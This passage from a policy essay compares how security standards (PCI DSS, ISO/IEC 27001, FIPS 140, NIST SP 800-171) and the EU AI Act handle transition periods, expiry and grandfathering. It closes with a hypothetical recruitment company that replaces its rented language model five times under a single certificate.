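- A later start date puts a new requirement in the text now but makes it binding only after a year or more.
- Expiry gives each certificate an end date, after which the holder has to meet whatever version then applies.
- An exemption for existing systems, often called grandfathering, lets anything in use before a cut-off date continue under the old rules, sometimes indefinitely.

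All of these except expiry add to the delay. In the D + T/2 model, T is the time an edition stands before the next one replaces it. A three-year overlap lengthens T by up to three years for organisations that wait until the overlap ends.

### Four changeovers in cybersecurity

Four security standards have recently used these tools in different ways. PCI DSS is the card industry's security standard, and ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does a product's encryption. NIST SP 800-171 covers sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' own systems.

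| Changeover | New version issued | Last date for new approvals under the old version | End of the old version | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 3.2.1 to 4.0 | 31 March 2022 | 31 March 2024 | 31 March 2024, with some new requirements starting a year later | 24 to 36 months |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2013 to 2022 | 25 October 2022 | 30 April 2024 | 31 October 2025 | 36 months |
| FIPS 140-2 to 140-3 | 22 March 2019 | 31 March 2022 (submissions) | 21 September 2026, for new systems only | 90 months |
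| SP 800-171 Revision 2 to 3, in defence contracts | 14 May 2024 | None set | None set | Open |

The payment card industry mostly delayed the dates when new requirements took effect. Sutcliffe (2023), in *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*, counts 64 new requirements in version 4.0, of which only 13 applied immediately to firms assessed against it. The other 51 became mandatory on 31 March 2025. Before version 4.0 was published, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Updated PCI DSS v4.0 Timeline* explained that firms would need the extra time to plan and install new safeguards.

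The PCI Security Standards Council kept to its dates, but existing assessment results stayed valid for their full term after it retired the old version. Firms are normally assessed once a year, so one that finished its assessment on 30 March 2025 could have skipped the 51 later requirements, and an assessor might first check them in March 2026, four years after publication. Small revisions took effect much faster. Version 4.0.1, which added and deleted no requirements, came out in June 2024, and endoflife.date's *PCI-DSS* page shows that version 4.0 ended that December.

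Certifiers had to be ready to audit against the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 before their clients could switch to it. The International Accreditation Forum's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) gave the bodies that supervise certifiers six months to prepare, and certifiers a year to complete their own transition. Certifiers' preparation could therefore take up a third of the 36-month transition period. By the end of October 2025, certifiers had to withdraw all remaining certificates for the 2013 edition or let them expire. NSAI, Ireland's national certifier, for example, announced the withdrawal in its *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Transition Policy*.

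It is unclear how much the move improved security. The new edition has 93 controls in its reference list instead of 114, and 11 of them are new. A certifier had to add at least one auditor-day for the transition, or half a day if it combined the transition with a renewal audit. The Forum required auditors to look beyond documents, especially for technical controls, but it also expected that the effect on certified organisations "need not be significant". A firm that missed the deadline lost its certificate, but many firms may have met it mostly by updating their paperwork.

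### A long overlap and a long queue

The FIPS changeover had the longest overlap and still left buyers short of approved products. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the government approved the new standard in March 2019, but laboratories could not submit modules under it until September 2020. The standard takes its requirements from a 2012 ISO document, so the technical text was seven years old at approval. NIST warned buyers that they might have few new modules to choose from for several years.

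NIST moved the FIPS 140-2 certificates to its Historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies may keep using the modules they cover in existing systems. Allison notes in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that agencies "should not include" these modules in new purchases, and warns that historical certificates weaken a defence contractor's evidence in an audit.

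Ten weeks later, NIST's *Modules In Process List* still had 181 modules, one of which had been waiting for review since August 2025. sec-certs' independent *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Intel module spent at least 341 days in the process, 250 of them waiting for a review to begin. NIST had tried to reduce the backlog by offering modules submitted before 2024 interim validations, which last two years instead of five.

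The validation queue has slowed the adoption of new encryption methods. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added two methods designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025. OpenSSL (2025) announced that October that it had submitted the module for validation, and the certificate came in November 2026, so NIST's part took about 13 of the 19 months. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either method. Web browsers already use such encryption, but a company that must use validated products has to wait for the certificate and then for its supplier to build the validated module into a product.

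A longer overlap would not have helped much, because there were too few reviewers. Expiry can also harm companies that are not responsible for renewing the certificates. Coalfire's *FedRAMP CSPs Face New Challenge* reports that many module certificates lapsed on 30 June 2022, which left cloud providers out of compliance with FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme. Those providers had often bought the modules from someone else and could not renew the certificates themselves.

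### A reference frozen to spare contractors

The US Department of Defense's standard cybersecurity clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, originally cited SP 800-171 without a revision number and required contractors to follow whichever version was in effect when the government invited bids. Lockheed Martin's *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 and DOD’s “Just-in-Time” Class Deviation* (2024) explains that this dynamic reference was meant to let the requirements evolve with the threats. Lockheed Martin also expected the move to Revision 3 to be a significant undertaking for the industry.

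The clause had no overlap period. A contract that the department put out for bids the day before NIST published Revision 3 would have required Revision 2, and one put out the day after would have required Revision 3. Most firms run one network for all their contracts, so a firm's first contract under Revision 3 could have forced it to convert its whole network, on a date that NIST chose for its own reasons.

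Contractors also faced a second set of rules under CMMC, a certification programme the department was preparing to check whether they had the required safeguards. The proposed CMMC rule named Revision 2. As Summit 7's *Crisis Averted* points out, a contractor would have had to adopt Revision 3 to satisfy the contract while maintaining Revision 2 to earn the certificate. A grace period of 6 to 18 months would only have postponed this conflict, because the department could not remove it without amending the certification rule.

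On 2 May 2024, twelve days before NIST published Revision 3, the department issued a class deviation, an order telling its contracting officers to use a different clause, which specifies Revision 2. The order took effect immediately, according to *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024). The department wanted to give industry "time for a more deliberate transition", as quoted in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Department of Defense Issues Class Deviation Delaying Application of NIST SP 800-171*.

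The department also needed time, as Clark Hill's *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements* notes. Like SP 800-53, Revision 3 leaves blanks for an agency to fill in, and the department did not publish its values for them until April 2025. Without the freeze, some contractors would have had to follow Revision 3 before its details were settled.

Freezing the reference was therefore sensible in May 2024, but the freeze has no end date. Mondaq's *US DoD Issues Class Deviation Delaying DFARS Implementation* explains that Revision 2 applies until the department rescinds the order. The final certification rule, issued in October 2024, also names Revision 2. According to Allison, enforcement of the rule's second level begins on 10 November 2026, which is 30 months after Revision 3 appeared.

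A clause could avoid both the sudden change and the open-ended freeze by making each new revision mandatory, say, 24 months after NIST publishes it. Contractors would then know the date at publication. The department could still postpone it, but would have to act and give a reason. Under the present order, the newer revision takes effect only if the department acts.

### When fixing a flaw ends the approval

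A FIPS certificate covers particular versions of a cryptographic module, so if the maker repairs a flaw in the module's code, the repaired version has no certificate yet. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* says that data encrypted with an unvalidated module "would be considered unprotected plaintext". An agency that installs the repair therefore falls out of compliance, even though the flawed version still complies.

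In May 2023, OpenSSL released version 3.0.9, which fixed a low-severity flaw in its module. The project had to submit that version for validation and announced the updated certificate in January 2024, about eight months after the release (OpenSSL, 2024).

Makers can limit the problem by keeping the validated part small. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 57 flaws disclosed since the release of another validated version, 3.1.2. Only six were in the validated module, and one of those affected only a newer version. For the other 51, users could update the rest of the library without changing the module. OpenSSL offers workarounds for the remaining five, but some are hard to follow. One is to avoid making a common type of digital signature where an attacker could be running software in the same data centre, which public cloud customers can hardly rule out.

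Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, has the same difficulty because each certificate covers a fixed configuration. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University about her team's analysis of vulnerabilities in certified products. Excluding smartcards, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities the team matched to certified products became public after the certification date. Makers therefore often need to change a product after its evaluation. This doesn't show that the evaluations were poor, since researchers go on examining a product for years.

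Some schemes have a lighter review for small changes. Under Common Criteria, a maker can document a minor change in a maintenance report instead of getting a full new certification (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023, *sec-certs*). Full certification can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The lighter review saves much of that time and money, but somebody must still decide which changes are minor, and users may have to wait for that decision.

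FedRAMP went further with a policy, announced in *Focusing on Delivery* (2025), that gives priority to updates that fix known vulnerabilities. FedRAMP concedes in the policy that a validated version containing the fix "might not exist yet". According to SafeLogic's *FedRAMP 20x Makes Cryptography Compliance Process Easier*, a cloud provider under the policy can either stay on the validated version or follow an "update stream" of newer versions from the maker of a validated module.

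As a result, at least one maker, Bouncy Castle (2025), began offering an update stream that August. It understands the policy to allow patches as long as the cryptographic functions stay the same. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) requires providers to record which of their modules are validated and which are update streams, with a grace period until June 2027.

These priorities seem right for a known flaw, but an update can introduce a new flaw that no laboratory has looked for. An outsider can see from the written record which code is running without a certificate, but the record can't replace a test. The policy also covers only cloud services, so an agency that runs the same module on its own servers must still follow NIST's stricter rule.

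### AI systems already on the EU market

Article 111 of the AI Act contains the EU's version of these tools. Parliament and the Council amended it in 2026, and the main dates are now as follows.

| Already on the market | Before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| The same kinds of system, if intended for public authorities | 2 December 2027 | Must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
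| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

The exemption does not cover banned practices. For ordinary high-risk systems in private hands, it has no end date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that these systems come under the high-risk requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them after the cut-off.

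The 2026 delay of the high-risk duties also moved this cut-off. Under the original dates, a recruitment tool first sold in January 2027 would have had to meet the requirements from the start. Now it may never have to, as long as its design stays much the same. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission explained that one unit lawfully on the market before the cut-off is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Companies therefore have a reason to release a product before the cut-off and avoid changing its design much afterwards.

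The meaning of "significant change" is harder to settle. A recital in the Act equates the phrase with "substantial modification", which excludes changes the provider planned in the first conformity assessment. Any other change is substantial if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. According to another recital, a new operating system or software architecture may affect compliance.

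The definition fits exempt systems badly, because they never had a first assessment under the Act. On a strict reading, no change to them counts as planned in advance, so almost any change to accuracy or data would bring the whole system under the Act. On a lenient reading, a system that never had to comply has no compliance to affect, so only a new purpose would count as a substantial modification. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and which changes bring exempt systems under the Act will depend largely on the reading it adopts.

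A strict reading would recreate the patch problem. If an exempt tool ranked older applicants unfairly, its provider might have to meet every high-risk requirement after fixing the model, but none if it left the model alone. Discrimination and privacy law would still apply, but the AI Act would give the provider a reason not to fix it. A lenient reading would remove that obstacle, but some systems would stay exempt for as long as companies sell them.

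The rule for general-purpose models avoids this dilemma by setting a deadline. Developers of models released before August 2025 have two years from then to comply, even if the models never change. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they don't have to do what is impossible, such as retraining an old model to correct something they did in the past, but they must disclose and justify what they leave out. A deadline would also work for high-risk systems, and the Act already sets one for those meant for public authorities.

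### One certificate, five models

A company that builds a product on another company's AI model will eventually have to change the product, because the model's developer will withdraw the model. In a hypothetical example, a company starts selling recruitment software in the EU in January 2028, using a rented language model. It also holds a three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management, with audits at months 12 and 24 and a renewal audit just before the certificate expires. Over those three years, it replaces the model four times.

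Before each release, the company runs the software on past applications from 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men. It requires the software to put forward at least 85% of each group, with the two rates no more than four percentage points apart.

| Model | Months in use | Women put forward | Men put forward | Audit while in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 7 | 88% | 90% | First certification |
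| 2 | 7 to 14 | 90% | 91% | Month 12 |
| 3 | 14 to 22 | 86% | 92% | None |
| 4 | 22 to 30 | 91% | 92% | Month 24 |
| 5 | 30 to 36 | 93% | 94% | Renewal |

The certificate stays valid throughout because it covers how the company manages AI, not any particular model. Model 3's gap of six points exceeds the company's own limit. The company releases it anyway because the developer is about to withdraw Model 2. No audit takes place in the eight months before Model 4 replaces Model 3. An auditor could find the failed test in the records at month 24, but only by choosing to look at that release.

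Under the AI Act, whether the company needs a new assessment depends on the replacement. The move to Model 2 was not a substantial modification, because the company planned it in its first assessment and the new model passed. Model 3 fell outside the plan and probably affected compliance, so the company should have carried out a new assessment. Model 4 needs one too if the company treats it as an unplanned repair. With Model 5, the company also lets the software interview applicants and reject them without human involvement. If that changes the purpose it originally assessed, the company needs a new assessment even though Model 5 has the best scores.

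Tying a certificate to one version, as FIPS 140 does, would require a new review for each of these changes, but the reviews would take too long. No model in the example lasts longer than eight months, and OpenSSL waited about 13 months for its certificate. At that pace, every replacement model would be retired before it was approved. The company would have to sell uncertified software or keep using a model that its developer no longer maintained.

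If the company had launched in November 2027 instead, its first version would have been exempt. It is unsettled whether the first replacement, seven months later, would count as a significant change in design if the new model had the same purpose. Under a strict reading, most products of this kind would lose the exemption within their first year, since few can keep one model for long. Under a lenient reading, the exemption could cover every model up to the fifth.

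An update stream for AI would need a different condition from the one for encryption. A laboratory can check that an encryption function is unchanged, because the same key and message must produce a correct and predictable result. Two language models rarely give identical answers, so a regulator would have to set limits on how far their results may differ. The regulator could let a company install an urgent safety repair once the new model passed tests chosen in advance, and require an outside review within, say, 60 days. The company would also need a contract in which its supplier guarantees a fixed model version and notice before any replacement, because the company can't test a change it doesn't know about.
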